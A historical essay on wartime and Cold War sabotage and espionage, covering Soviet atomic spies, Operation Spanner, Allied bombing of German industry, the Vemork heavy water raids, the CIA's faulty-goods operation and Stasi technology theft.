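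Soviet leaders did not consider the bomb urgent until Hiroshima, and by then sabotage could no longer stop the Americans from getting it. Only a Soviet bomb could end the American monopoly. Sabotage could still have slowed the growth of the American arsenal, though. The arsenal held only thirteen weapons in 1947, according to later official figures, and serious damage to the Hanford reactors would have kept it small for longer. The lack of any known attempt therefore needs a further explanation.

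One reason Soviet intelligence was unlikely to order its spies to sabotage the American bomb programme is that it valued their continued access to atomic research. After Greenglass left the army, his handlers urged him to enrol at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, and offered to pay his tuition, but the university rejected him. Another source's handlers were disappointed when he turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons. Fuchs was even more valuable in place, since he could report on the British programme after he left the American one.

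The spies may also have been unwilling to sabotage the project. Most had volunteered out of sympathy for communism. Hall told the Soviet contact who recruited him that the Soviet Union ought to keep up with the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Someone with that motive would have reason to share the bomb's design, but might well refuse to ruin his colleagues' experiments.

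The project's size probably mattered less. The Americans enriched uranium by several methods, made plutonium, and worked on two types of bomb, so damage to one plant would have left the other routes open. Soviet officials may have reasoned this way, but that is a guess based on how the project was organised. Duplication gave the least protection at Los Alamos, where the three best-known spies worked, because both types of bomb depended on that laboratory.

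The record of Soviet espionage is incomplete. Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer until 2019, and QUANTUM, MAR and several others are still known only by their codenames. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that Seborer passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. An unknown agent could have spoiled a part or a measurement, and the staff of a new and unreliable plant would have blamed the equipment. However, the evidence includes Soviet telegrams that American codebreakers decrypted and notes taken from the KGB's files. These sources show handlers asking for information. A serious sabotage campaign ordered by Moscow should have left some trace in them, although a single act by one agent could easily have left none.

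### What the United States could see and do

American officials knew far less about the Soviet programme. OSTI notes that the American and British secret services had no agents in Moscow during the war. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt recalls how he and other analysts afterwards pieced together a picture of the programme from scraps of evidence, including traces of German scientists who had gone to work in the Soviet Union.

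Western intelligence got its best lead in December 1946, when an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of calcium a day for shipment east. Lowenhaupt explains in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that very pure calcium could be used to turn uranium compounds into metal for reactors, and that the Soviet order for thirty tons a month was far beyond any normal industrial need. An intelligence report held by the National Security Archive, an American collection of declassified documents, treats the calcium's use for making uranium or thorium metal as a "virtual certainty" by the end of 1947.

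The analysts inferred from the quantity of calcium that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors, but thought that they had too little uranium to run them and that the work was going badly. In June 1947 the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb. They thought the first Soviet experimental reactor had started in mid or late 1947, but it had been running since Christmas Day 1946. In mid-1949 they still expected a test in mid-1950 at the earliest and more probably in mid-1953. Lowenhaupt blames hubris, since nobody considered that the Russians might have full engineering information or more uranium than the analysts believed.

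The main American effort at denial rested on the same belief about uranium. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, tried to keep the world's supply in Western hands and claimed in December 1945 to control 90 per cent of known uranium and thorium. Before Germany surrendered, he had bombers destroy the uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because it lay in the future Soviet zone. American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory they were about to hand over. Holloway points out that more uranium turned up once governments looked for it, above all in the Ore Mountains of eastern Germany. Groves's policy made the Soviet search more expensive and probably slower, but could not prevent a Soviet bomb.

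Export controls had a similar aim. American officials restricted exports of vacuum pumps in April 1946, which stopped a large Soviet order in New York. When they learned that the Bitterfeld plant was short of pumps and heat-resistant steel, the American command in Germany halted deliveries to the Soviet zone. Lowenhaupt was unsure whether the controls slowed the Soviet programme, and thought their clearest effect was to push Soviet-bloc industry into making a wider range of goods.

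In January 1946 Groves wrote that if a country that was not a firm ally began to make atomic weapons, the United States should destroy its capacity to make them before it became a threat. Some officers and commentators argued for preventive war in the following years, but Harry Truman's administration never adopted the idea. In 1946 the administration proposed instead to place dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

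An attack faced several practical obstacles. The American arsenal was tiny until 1948, and planners did not know where all the important Soviet plants were. Soviet troops could have responded by advancing into Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic offensive against Soviet cities would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender. Many officials also found an unprovoked attack repugnant. The intelligence estimates made waiting look safer than it was, because the United States had little reason to start a war immediately if it expected the Soviet Union to need four more years to build a bomb.

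Sabotage was the only form of damage that the United States and Britain prepared. Eric Welsh, the MI6 officer who led British atomic intelligence and had organised the wartime sabotage of a heavy water plant in Norway, had an agent at Bitterfeld. In the spring of 1948 he suggested that the agent contaminate the calcium, so that uranium made with it would be useless in a reactor. An American colleague found a suitable contaminant, and officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, agreed to lend it. Chemists and physicists in both countries worked out the amounts and judged that the Soviets would probably notice only that the metal was impure, although a routine American test would have shown that a whole batch was bad. The planners decided to go ahead with the plan, which they called Operation Spanner.

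Bitterfeld then stopped distilling calcium for about a year. The agent grew afraid of being caught and refused to add as much of the contaminant as the plan required. The Soviet test in August 1949 ended the plan, and the material went back to Washington without any paperwork.

This account rests largely on one participant's memory, but it does not fit easily with the idea that intelligence services always protect a good source. Lowenhaupt describes the agent as supplying monthly shipment figures box by box, yet Welsh was prepared to risk him. The agent's value may have been about to fall, since the Soviet Union was planning its own calcium plants and he could report little from beyond the German border. The two governments were also well ahead in the race and had almost nothing to copy from Bitterfeld. Lowenhaupt mentions that American industry did not even want the plant's improved process.

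Operation Spanner would probably not have delayed the Soviet bomb for long. By mid-1949, American analysts estimated that the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but probably only 850 tons of uranium. Once Soviet engineers had traced the fault, they could have thrown away a lot of bad calcium and carried on. They would have lost the uranium already spoiled and the months spent finding out why a reactor would not run.

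## German war industry under Allied bombing and the Norwegian heavy water plant

The United States and Britain never carried out Operation Spanner, so nobody learned how quickly Soviet engineers would have recovered from bad calcium. The evidence on how German industry recovered from damage in the Second World War is far better, because the Allies bombed it for years and then examined its records. Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, yet German armaments production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944. It collapsed only after the bombers turned to synthetic fuel plants and railways.

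Although bombing is an overt attack rather than sabotage, the owner of a stopped machine has much the same options after either. The German case shows how much those options can achieve in a large defence industrial base (the firms, workers, plants, materials and suppliers that make a state's weapons). A young weapons programme with one vital plant may have far fewer options, and the Allied attacks on Norwegian heavy water are a useful test of whether it does.

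### What the Bombing Survey found

The main source on the damage is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945). The American Secretary of War set it up in November 1944, with places for 300 civilians and 850 military staff. Its teams followed close behind the advancing armies. They inspected several hundred plants and towns, collected production records, and questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving political and military leaders. They could not visit targets in territory that Soviet troops held.

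According to these records, the German air force accepted 15,596 new aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944. The German statistician Rolf Wagenführ compiled an index of all armaments production, with January and February 1942 as 100. It averaged 142 in 1942, 222 in 1943 and 277 in 1944, and peaked at 322 in July 1944.

The aircraft figures make the growth look larger than it was, because German firms were switching from bombers to fighters, which take less material. The Survey's staff also could not account for many of the fighters recorded as built in 1944, and thought some might have existed only on paper.

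A bigger difficulty is that output might have grown even faster without the bombing. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, points out that measuring the loss properly would require a model of the whole German war economy, which nobody has built. A smaller British survey used a simpler method, comparing monthly figures from April 1943 to June 1944 for 21 heavily bombed towns and 14 that had escaped most damage. Total output grew in both groups, but in the bombed towns it fell 13.7 per cent short of the level in the others. The loss of war production was only 6 per cent, and it shrank over time.

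### How factories absorbed the damage

In 1943 American planners chose to bomb ball bearing production because they saw it as a likely bottleneck. Bearings let the moving parts of engines and vehicles turn smoothly, and about half of Germany's came from plants around Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers damaged these plants so badly that their September output was 35 per cent of the earlier level. If other German plants kept up their usual production, the country had lost about a third of its supply. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked again. The Germans shot down 62 and damaged another 138, and the Americans did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months.

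The Survey found no evidence that these raids measurably affected essential war production. A large reserve of bearings gave German firms their first protection, because assembly lines could keep running after the plants had stopped. A reserve only postpones a shortage, but it gives managers time to find other solutions.

Engineers used that time to redesign equipment so that it needed fewer ball bearings. The economist Mancur Olson put this kind of substitution at the centre of his explanation in 1962. According to Harrison's essay for the economics website VoxEU, Olson thought it a mistake to call any good essential, since only some of its uses are. German firms had fitted ball bearings in many machines that would have run well enough on plain bearings, which have no balls or rollers. They could switch those machines and save the ball bearings for equipment that needed them.

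Olson therefore criticised economic models in which every product needs a fixed quantity of every input. In such a model, a country that loses a third of its ball bearings also loses a third of everything that contains them. In practice, it can give up the least important third of its uses for ball bearings. Olson found the same pattern in Britain, where by 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war. British farmers made up only part of the loss, but calories per person stayed about the same because a rich country has many inessential uses of food that it can cut.

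German industry also had spare capacity. The Survey's staff found that much of it worked a single shift throughout the war and the average working week was shorter than Britain's. When bombs wrecked a machine, managers could often use an idle one instead. Historians have since criticised the Survey's picture of a half-mobilised Germany. Harrison accepts the criticism but argues that the economy could adapt anyway. Even a country with full employment can move workers and machines to more urgent tasks, although it loses what they were making before.

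Repairs were quicker than the ruins suggested because bombs damaged factory buildings much more than the machine tools inside them. The German government appointed a commissioner for ball bearings who could requisition any men and materials he wanted. By autumn 1944, output was back to its earlier level despite further raids.

Aircraft manufacturers relied heavily on dispersing production among many small sites. In the last week of February 1944, American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on German aircraft plants, and within a few weeks they had hit every known one. The German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. By then a special staff under Albert Speer, the armaments minister, was bringing idle capacity into use, cutting the number of aircraft types and drawing on stocks of parts.

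Dispersal made production less efficient, though. Acceptances of the main German fighter, the Messerschmitt 109, fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December, partly because bad weather held up test flights. German sources that Harrison cites estimated that dispersal alone reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. The small sites also had to keep larger stocks because they depended more on the railways.

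Civilians bore much of the remaining burden. The British comparison of towns suggests that German officials became better at protecting war production at the expense of other industries. Speer later estimated that between 1 and 1.5 million people were working on air-raid precautions and bomb repair in 1944. Bombing could therefore weaken Germany even where armaments output kept rising, because these people could have been doing other work.

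Schweinfurt is also weaker evidence of resilience than it appears, because a four-month break from attack gave German engineers time to move machines and change designs. They might not have managed this under weekly raids. The Survey's staff concluded that disabling a whole industry with the weapons of 1943 and early 1944 would have required continuous attacks. American losses made such attacks impossible until long-range fighters could escort the bombers.

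### The pause of 1943

Armaments production did stop growing in mid-1943, when Wagenführ's index reached a little over 230, and it stayed near that level until early 1944. The historian Adam Tooze, in his 2007 book on the German war economy, attributes the pause mainly to the Battle of the Ruhr, a British-led bombing campaign against the district's dams and a dozen of its towns from March to July 1943. The Ruhr had held 69 per cent of Germany's steel capacity before the war. If Tooze is right, the bombers had found a bottleneck in arms production a year before they attacked synthetic fuel.

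At the average pace of the previous year and a half, the index would have reached about 285 by January 1944. It stood at 241, some 15 per cent lower. Some slowdown was likely even without the bombing, because Speer's ministry had already removed the worst inefficiencies.

The bombing of the Ruhr explains only part of this. The Survey's figures show that steel production there fell by about 10 per cent during the attacks and did not fully recover that year. Steel firms lost more output to work stoppages during air-raid alerts than to bomb damage. Harrison considers Tooze's explanation reasonable but incomplete, because a slowdown in aircraft production was a major part of the pause. Bombers had destroyed Germany's main aluminium processing plant at Ludwigshafen, far from the Ruhr, and aircraft firms were dispersing their factories. Tooze is therefore probably right that bombing stopped the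 growth of output, but he seems to overstate the Ruhr's role. Growth resumed in 1944, so the Allies had not found a bottleneck they could block permanently with the effort they were making.

### Fuel and railways

Germany had little natural oil. Thirteen plants that made fuel from coal were its main source of liquid fuel and almost its only source of aviation petrol. American bombers began a sustained campaign against the plants in May 1944. According to the Strategic Bombing Survey, their output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

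The German government responded as it had at Schweinfurt, by appointing another commissioner, and gave him as many as 350,000 men. But a synthetic fuel plant was a vast, connected installation that engineers could not easily break up and disperse. There was also less room for substitution, which Olson treated as having reached its limit with fuel because the synthetic plants were themselves a substitute for imported oil. In August 1944 the Soviet army then overran Germany's most important alternative source, the Romanian oilfields.

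Above all, the Allies kept bombing the same plants. Leuna, the largest plant, closed after a raid on 12 May and was partly working again about ten days later. Bombers hit it again on 28 May, and by early July it had recovered to 75 per cent of capacity. Further raids closed it three times in July. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, one and a half times the tonnage dropped on the whole ball-bearing industry. From the first attack to the end of the war, its output averaged 9 per cent of capacity.

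Germany used up its fuel stocks in about six months. In December 1944 the army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied supplies. Early in 1945, 1,200 German tanks massed on the Vistula could not move, and the Soviet army overran them. Many of the new fighters were also useless without petrol or trained pilots.

The campaign also reduced the supply of nitrogen, which the fuel plants made for explosives and fertiliser. German officials protected ammunition production by taking nitrogen away from farmers. This worked well at first, but by the end of 1944 there was little left to take, and factories began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

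The railways were an even more general weakness. In September 1944, bombers began heavy attacks on stations, bridges and lines, and blocked the main canals. The number of wagons loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 at the beginning of March. Factories and the locomotives that supplied them ran short of coal.

Harrison explains why the economy could not adapt to the attacks on the railways as it had to other losses. A factory that lost its supplier could draw on a stock in another town or buy from someone else, but only if trains could deliver the goods. Dispersal had increased this dependence by splitting single factories into workshops that sent parts to one another. The railways were therefore a bottleneck for nearly every industry, but no individual bridge or station was, so the Allies had to attack many of them at the same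 time.

The evidence that railway damage ruined armaments production is good but not conclusive. The British survey found that traffic fell in the 23 railway districts that Allied aircraft had attacked but not in the other eight. Armaments production declined one or two months later. But this second finding rests on ten months of data from a period when everything in Germany was collapsing. Brauer and van Tuyll, in *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, contend that the damage mainly kept finished weapons from reaching the front. Harrison replies that the paralysis of industry in the Ruhr shows production suffered too.

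The two surveys also disagreed about fuel. The Americans thought the Allies should have attacked the fuel plants earlier and more often. The British thought fuel supplies collapsed mainly because the railways could no longer bring materials to the plants or distribute stocks. Solly Zuckerman, the lead author of the British report, had been responsible for the wartime plan to bomb the French railways, so he had some reason to favour that explanation. In both the fuel and rail campaigns, however, lasting damage took repeated attacks on something most of the war effort depended on. The American survey found no indispensable industry that a single attack had permanently put out of action.

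### Heavy water

A small weapons programme may depend on one plant, so a few saboteurs might set it back as much as thousands of bombers set back German industry. The German nuclear project seemed to be such a programme. Its physicists needed heavy water for a reactor because they had given up on graphite after testing graphite that contained boron, which absorbs neutrons. The only source of heavy water in occupied Europe was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in Norway.

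*The (In)visible Hand* (Horn, Kiras and Spencer, 2021), a collection of case studies on sabotage, describes several attempts to stop production at the Norwegian heavy water plant. First, the plant's production chief, Jomar Brun, added cod liver oil to the heavy water, which made it foam and halted work without any obvious cause. Brun escaped to Britain in the autumn of 1942. The British then tried to land 34 soldiers near the plant in two gliders. Both gliders crashed, and the Gestapo executed the survivors. The Germans learned the target from a captured map and strengthened the plant's defences.

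In February 1943 the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation for sabotage in occupied countries, parachuted in six Norwegians to join four others already in Norway. The six had practised placing explosives on replicas of the plant's equipment. On the night of 27 February the men climbed out of a deep ravine, and two of them entered the plant through a cable duct that Brun had described to the planners. The explosives destroyed almost 1,000 pounds of heavy water and eighteen of the cells used to concentrate it. Nobody was killed. Although the men wore uniform, this was sabotage rather than overt attack because they relied on secret access to the machines.

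The Allies initially estimated that heavy water production might not resume for 24 months after the raid, but repairs took only six weeks. The Germans sent some heavy water back from Germany to restart the process. Since the lost stock amounted to about two months' production, the raid deprived the German project of roughly three and a half months' supply.

Norwegian workers then returned to Brun's method, this time with vegetable oil, and cut production by two-thirds. Nine weeks of this would have deprived the Germans of as much output as the six weeks of repairs. The method required fewer resources and was less conspicuous than explosives, but it endangered agents who were also reporting on the plant.

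The Allies thought a second sabotage raid would be too dangerous, so on 16 November 1943 they sent almost 200 American bombers. Some hit a fertiliser plant by mistake, and 22 Norwegian civilians died. Accounts of the damage differ, but the Germans decided to stop production at Vemork by the end of the month and move the remaining heavy water and equipment to Germany. On 20 February 1944, a small team led by Knut Haukelid, one of the original saboteurs, sank the ferry carrying the stock across a lake. It went down with 39 drums containing 614 kilograms of heavy water.

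The February raid, the best-known part of this story, therefore did not end production. SOE's official historian still called it "the perfect instance of the strategic possibilities of sabotage". Horn and colleagues also regard it as strategically important, but as one of a series of actions that included contamination and bombing. Rovner and colleagues worry more generally that dramatic wartime stories like this one suggest that a few daring people can change the course of a war.

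The attacks probably did not prevent a German bomb, because German leaders had largely given up on one before the saboteurs arrived. Speer wrote in his memoirs that he abandoned the idea by the autumn of 1942, after physicists told him not to expect anything for three or four years. He was not a disinterested witness, but the project's small size fits his account. The physicists continued their reactor research but had not achieved a chain reaction when the war ended.

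The Soviet timetable supports the same conclusion. The Soviet Union took two years and eight months to go from its first reactor to its first bomb, even with a stolen design and enormous resources. At that pace, Germany would have needed a working reactor by September 1942, five months before the raid, to test a bomb by May 1945.

The attacks may well have prevented a working reactor. The Allies had good reason to make them, because they knew that Germany had uranium and was increasing heavy water production, but did not know whether its physicists were trying to build a weapon. Ten men and some explosives were little to risk for the chance to delay a programme that might have produced an atomic bomb. The case is good evidence that sabotage can hurt a programme with a single source of an important material. Germany was not making a determined effort to build a weapon, so the case does little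 to show that sabotage can stop a government that is.

### From bombing to sabotage

Thousands of tons of bombs did not stop German armaments production, so smaller, secret damage to most factories was unlikely to stop it either. SOE reported 219 acts of sabotage in French factories or against public works between July and September 1943 alone. From that December it also tried to pressure French factory owners by combining sabotage with the threat of bombing. Horn and colleagues judge that this scheme contributed only modestly to denying Germany aircraft parts and other supplies.

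However, the weight of explosive is a poor measure of damage. Over the whole war, about 20 per cent of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The bombs mostly damaged buildings, and many of the machines survived. The saboteurs at Vemork could attach their explosives to individual cells and destroy the stock of heavy water at the same time. According to SOE, a French aluminium factory that its agents attacked in July 1943 had regained only half its capacity by the end of October. A synthetic rubber plant at Hüls that American bombers hit that June was back to 72 per cent after three months. Two plants are weak evidence, and SOE had reason to present its work as successful, but sabotage did not always do less lasting harm than bombing.

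Saboteurs found it much harder than bombers to attack the same target again. A successful raid alerts the guards and often closes off the only way in, as the Allies found at Vemork. If Leuna had suffered a single attack, however precise, its engineers would probably have restored much of its output within weeks. An insider who contaminates a product can do repeated damage, but only until the plant's staff find the cause.

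Sabotage can still work if a short delay is enough. On the night of the Normandy landings in June 1944, French resistance fighters cut railway lines at 950 points. German engineers could repair the lines, but an SS armoured division took sixteen days to reach Normandy, a journey that normally took three. The delay mattered because the Allies were landing troops in the meantime.

The bombers also missed at least one bottleneck, Germany's electricity supply. Allied planners left power stations alone, partly because they believed that engineers could cover any loss by switching electricity between regions. The Survey found that this belief was wrong. Supply was precarious throughout the war, and secret minutes show that German officials worried the Allies would find out. Destroying 45 large stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of the country's generating capacity.

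A spy in the right office could have told the Allies this, but saboteurs could not easily have acted on it, because they would have had to get into dozens of guarded stations at about the same time. Five large stations accounted for only 8 per cent of capacity. A good sabotage target is a bottleneck that is important, hard to replace and small enough for a few people to destroy. Vemork met these conditions, at least for a few months, but hardly anything in the ordinary German arms industry did.

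### A worked example

Suppose a country builds 100 aircraft engines a month, 10 of them at one plant, and its air force holds 30 finished engines in reserve. Saboteurs wreck the plant, and repairs take four months. The country builds 40 fewer engines, but the reserve covers the first three months of lost output. The air force goes short by 10 engines, all in the fourth month, which is 0.8 per cent of a year's production.

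The result changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Engines short |
|---|---|
| Three months' reserve, four months' repair | 10 |
| The other plants also raise their output by 5 per cent | 0 |
| The saboteurs also destroy the reserve | 40 |
| A second attack closes the plant for another four months as soon as it reopens | 50 |
| The plant is instead the only maker of a part that every engine needs | 100 |

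In the second case, the other plants build 4.5 extra engines a month, so the air force draws only 22 engines from its reserve and still has 8 when the plant reopens. In the last case, the country has three months' stock of the missing part, so all engine production stops in the fourth month. One extra month of repairs would then reduce output by another 100 engines, compared with 10 in the first case.

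## Soviet theft of Western technology and the American supply of faulty goods

In the 1980s, Soviet agents were already collecting Western machines, chips and blueprints for Soviet factories, so the CIA could sabotage Soviet industry by making some of these faulty and letting the agents take them. This was easier than the sabotage at Vemork, where Norwegians had to parachute in and climb through a cable duct to blow up the heavy water cells.

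### Theft to order

By the 1970s the Soviet Union trailed the West by more than a decade in computers and microelectronics. It had good scientists, but its managers struggled to turn laboratory results into products. As Gus Weiss recounts in *Duping the Soviets* (1996), the Soviet leadership responded in 1970 by creating Directorate T, a part of the KGB that collected foreign science and technology. Its operating arm was Line X. Weiss was an economist who had worked on computer exports under Richard Nixon and later joined Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff.

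*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes how design bureaus in twelve Soviet defence industries requested particular documents or equipment. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, turned these requests into lists, set aside money and assigned each item to one or more agencies. The main collectors were the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) and the East European services. The ministries then evaluated what they had received and estimated how much it had saved them. In the early 1980s, for example, the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work.

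Between 1976 and 1980 the programme brought in more than 400,000 technical documents and 30,000 pieces of equipment. Soviet engineers used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents to improve weapons and other military equipment. About 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, so much of this was not theft. But the intelligence services were involved in about 90 per cent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant.

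American officials claimed that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that, according to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, the technology raised the technical level of 66 per cent of the projects and shortened or eliminated stages of research in 27 per cent. Only 7 per cent were new projects or changed direction. Soviet officials estimated that stolen documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years. Overall, though, the Pentagon's analysts thought that the Soviet Union took about as long as before to bring advanced weapons into service, so it gained mainly in their quality. These estimates need some caution, because Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings and the Pentagon was arguing for tighter export controls.

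### What Farewell revealed

American officials knew little about this system until 1981. Weiss and a few colleagues had suspected a coordinated effort for years, but intelligence officials told them there was no evidence. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated Directorate T's acquisitions, gave French intelligence some 4,000 documents. The French called him Farewell. President François Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July and passed on the material.

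The documents identified more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and gave more than 100 leads to people Line X had recruited. They also showed which requests remained unfilled. Weiss puts Line X's success rate at two-thirds to three-quarters, whereas according to the white paper, all collectors together filled about a third of requests each year. The two figures may be compatible, because unfilled requests stayed on the list. If agencies fill a third of the outstanding requests each year, they will have filled about 70 per cent of the original ones after three years.

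### Altering the goods

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply some of the missing items itself, in versions that would look genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan was enthusiastic. The CIA worked with the Defense Department and the FBI, and American companies helped prepare the goods. According to Weiss, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

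The American supply of faulty goods was sabotage through the Soviet Union's own supply chain, and Soviet theft made it easier. The CIA could see from the Soviet list of requests what Soviet industry could not make for itself. Soviet agents would take the goods past the guards and give them to the engineers who needed them. An engineer with a stolen turbine could hardly ask the manufacturer about a fault, and his government could not complain without admitting the theft. The United States also had little to learn from Soviet electronics, so it lost little by using the channel for sabotage.

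The faulty goods had to work well enough to pass inspection, so the CIA risked handing over useful technology along with the faults. Faults in a chemical plant or a gas pipeline could also kill civilians.

Weiss argued that the United States would gain even if a double agent revealed the plan, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. That distrust could slow Soviet work. Suppose a sound stolen design saves a ministry six months, an altered one sets it back two years, and a two-month test always finds the fault. Testing every design is worthwhile if managers believe that more than one in twelve is altered, but each sound design then saves four months instead of six. The ministry would lose this time even if the CIA had altered nothing, because managers decide whether to test based on what they believe.

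If testing is unreliable, the managers may reject good material too. In 1941 an accurate report on the atomic bomb went unused partly because Lavrentiy Beria suspected a British deception. Still, spies already have to worry about deception, and another KGB veteran later said his service had checked its secret purchases thoroughly.

Weiss, who proposed the operation, calls it a great success and says that the Soviets never detected it, but he names no plant and gives no figure for the losses. His claim that it went undetected is also hard to reconcile with his argument about suspicion, because an undetected operation cannot make anyone distrustful.

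The CIA also used Vetrov's information to expose Soviet spies, which limited the sabotage. Casey sent his deputy to warn the NATO governments, and about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were expelled or compromised. This closed many of the channels through which the CIA could have sent more faulty goods. By then the agency could expect no more documents from Vetrov. At about the time Weiss met Casey, Soviet police had arrested Vetrov for killing a fellow KGB officer. He was executed in 1983 after investigators discovered his spying.

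Line X's technology collection in Europe may never have recovered from the expulsions, but Weiss's view that Soviet collection as a whole never did seems too strong. In 1985 the Pentagon expected the Soviets to fill more than 5,000 requests in the five years to that December, up from 3,500 in the previous five. East Germany's intake of secret technical information was also still rising and peaked in 1988.

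### The Siberian pipeline explosion

The most famous claim about the operation, that it blew up a gas pipeline in 1982, comes mainly from Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force who served on Reagan's National Security Council staff. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) quotes his memoir. Reed wrote that the KGB tried to steal control software from a Canadian supplier, and that American intelligence first altered the software so that, after a while, it set the pumps and valves to produce pressures the pipe could not bear. He recalled that the White House learned of the explosion from infrared satellites.

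Reed was well placed to hear of such an operation, and Weiss's article gives the story some support by mentioning flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. The article mentions neither software nor an explosion, though secrecy rules may have limited what Weiss could write. In a column in the Taipei Times (2004), William Safire, who had worked with Weiss under Nixon, also described an explosion caused by CIA sabotage, but he did not witness it and may have heard the story from Weiss or Reed. The National Security Archive had found no primary documents on the explosion when it published its account.

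Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, said in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that the CIA was not responsible. He knew of only one gas explosion there that year, near Tobolsk in April. A government commission blamed the builders, who had not put a bend in the pipe to absorb changes in temperature or weighed it down in the marsh. The pipe rose out of the ground on a warm day, shrank in the cold night and snapped. Workers repaired the damage in a day. The pipeline supplied the Soviet city of Chelyabinsk, not Western Europe.

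The KGB officer had reason to deny an American success, and an explosion could have happened outside his region. But his account includes a place, a mechanism and an official inquiry, whereas the accounts of sabotage give different dates. Reed placed the explosion in the summer, and the National Security Archive placed it around the end of October. If Reed meant the April blast, the CIA had only about three months after Weiss's proposal to alter the software, deliver it and wait for Soviet engineers to install it.

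The explosion is therefore too poorly documented to serve as evidence of what sabotage can achieve. The broader supply of faulty goods is better documented, because Weiss helped to plan it and described it in a CIA journal, but no reliable measure of the damage exists.

### What East Germany gained

The gains from theft are easier to measure because a database kept by East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that the Stasi received from its sources in the West between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source and keywords describing the contents of each. About two-thirds of the items that economists could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics.

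Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to test whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. They measured total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the amount of labour and capital used. In simplified form, they estimated

change in ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ × (S / Y) + other factors

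where A_W and A_E are the productivity of an industry in West and East Germany, S is the number of items the Stasi received over three years, and Y is the East German industry's output in millions of euros. The change in the gap is measured over the next three years. The other factors include patent applications, the initial gap, lasting differences between industries and events that affected all industries in the same year.

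The preferred estimate of ρ was −0.049, meaning that more information went with a narrower gap. An increase of 1.4 items per million euros of output, a typical variation in the data, reduced the gap by about 7 per cent over three years. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items, and it was greatest in industries already close to the West German level.

The Stasi may have spied more for industries that were going to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who had been active from the start, and then using the sudden loss of informants. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also found that the espionage had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if the Stasi didn't share the information with those other countries.

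The total benefit is less certain. In the published version of their study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Their 2017 paper had implied only about 2 per cent. It estimated that West German productivity was 189 per cent above East Germany's in 1989, and that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. The 2017 estimate for electronics showed a much larger effect. West German productivity in that sector was 416 per cent above East Germany's, or about five times as high, and would have been 562 per cent above it without espionage.

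The 2017 paper also found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research, as measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had already argued from Stasi files that the effort ultimately failed, because it drew resources away from research and its secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson accept that domestic research suffered but still consider the programme a success.

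Patent counts may exaggerate the harm to domestic innovation, since engineers could not safely patent a stolen design. But the study may also miss some of the harm because it measures changes over only three years. A stolen drawing can help within that time, while the effects of engineers never learning to design things for themselves may take longer to appear. The study's allowance for lasting differences between industries could also hide a slow decline. The evidence that theft raised productivity is therefore fairly good, but the long-term harm remains uncertain.

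### Copying chips

Soviet microelectronics shows how the drawbacks of copying could build up. According to Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, as quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the industry, gave his engineers an American SN-51 chip and three months to copy it "one-for-one". Asia Times (2022) reports that engineers at Zelenograd, the closed city at the centre of the industry, later wanted to develop their own design, but their superiors told them to copy another American chip instead.

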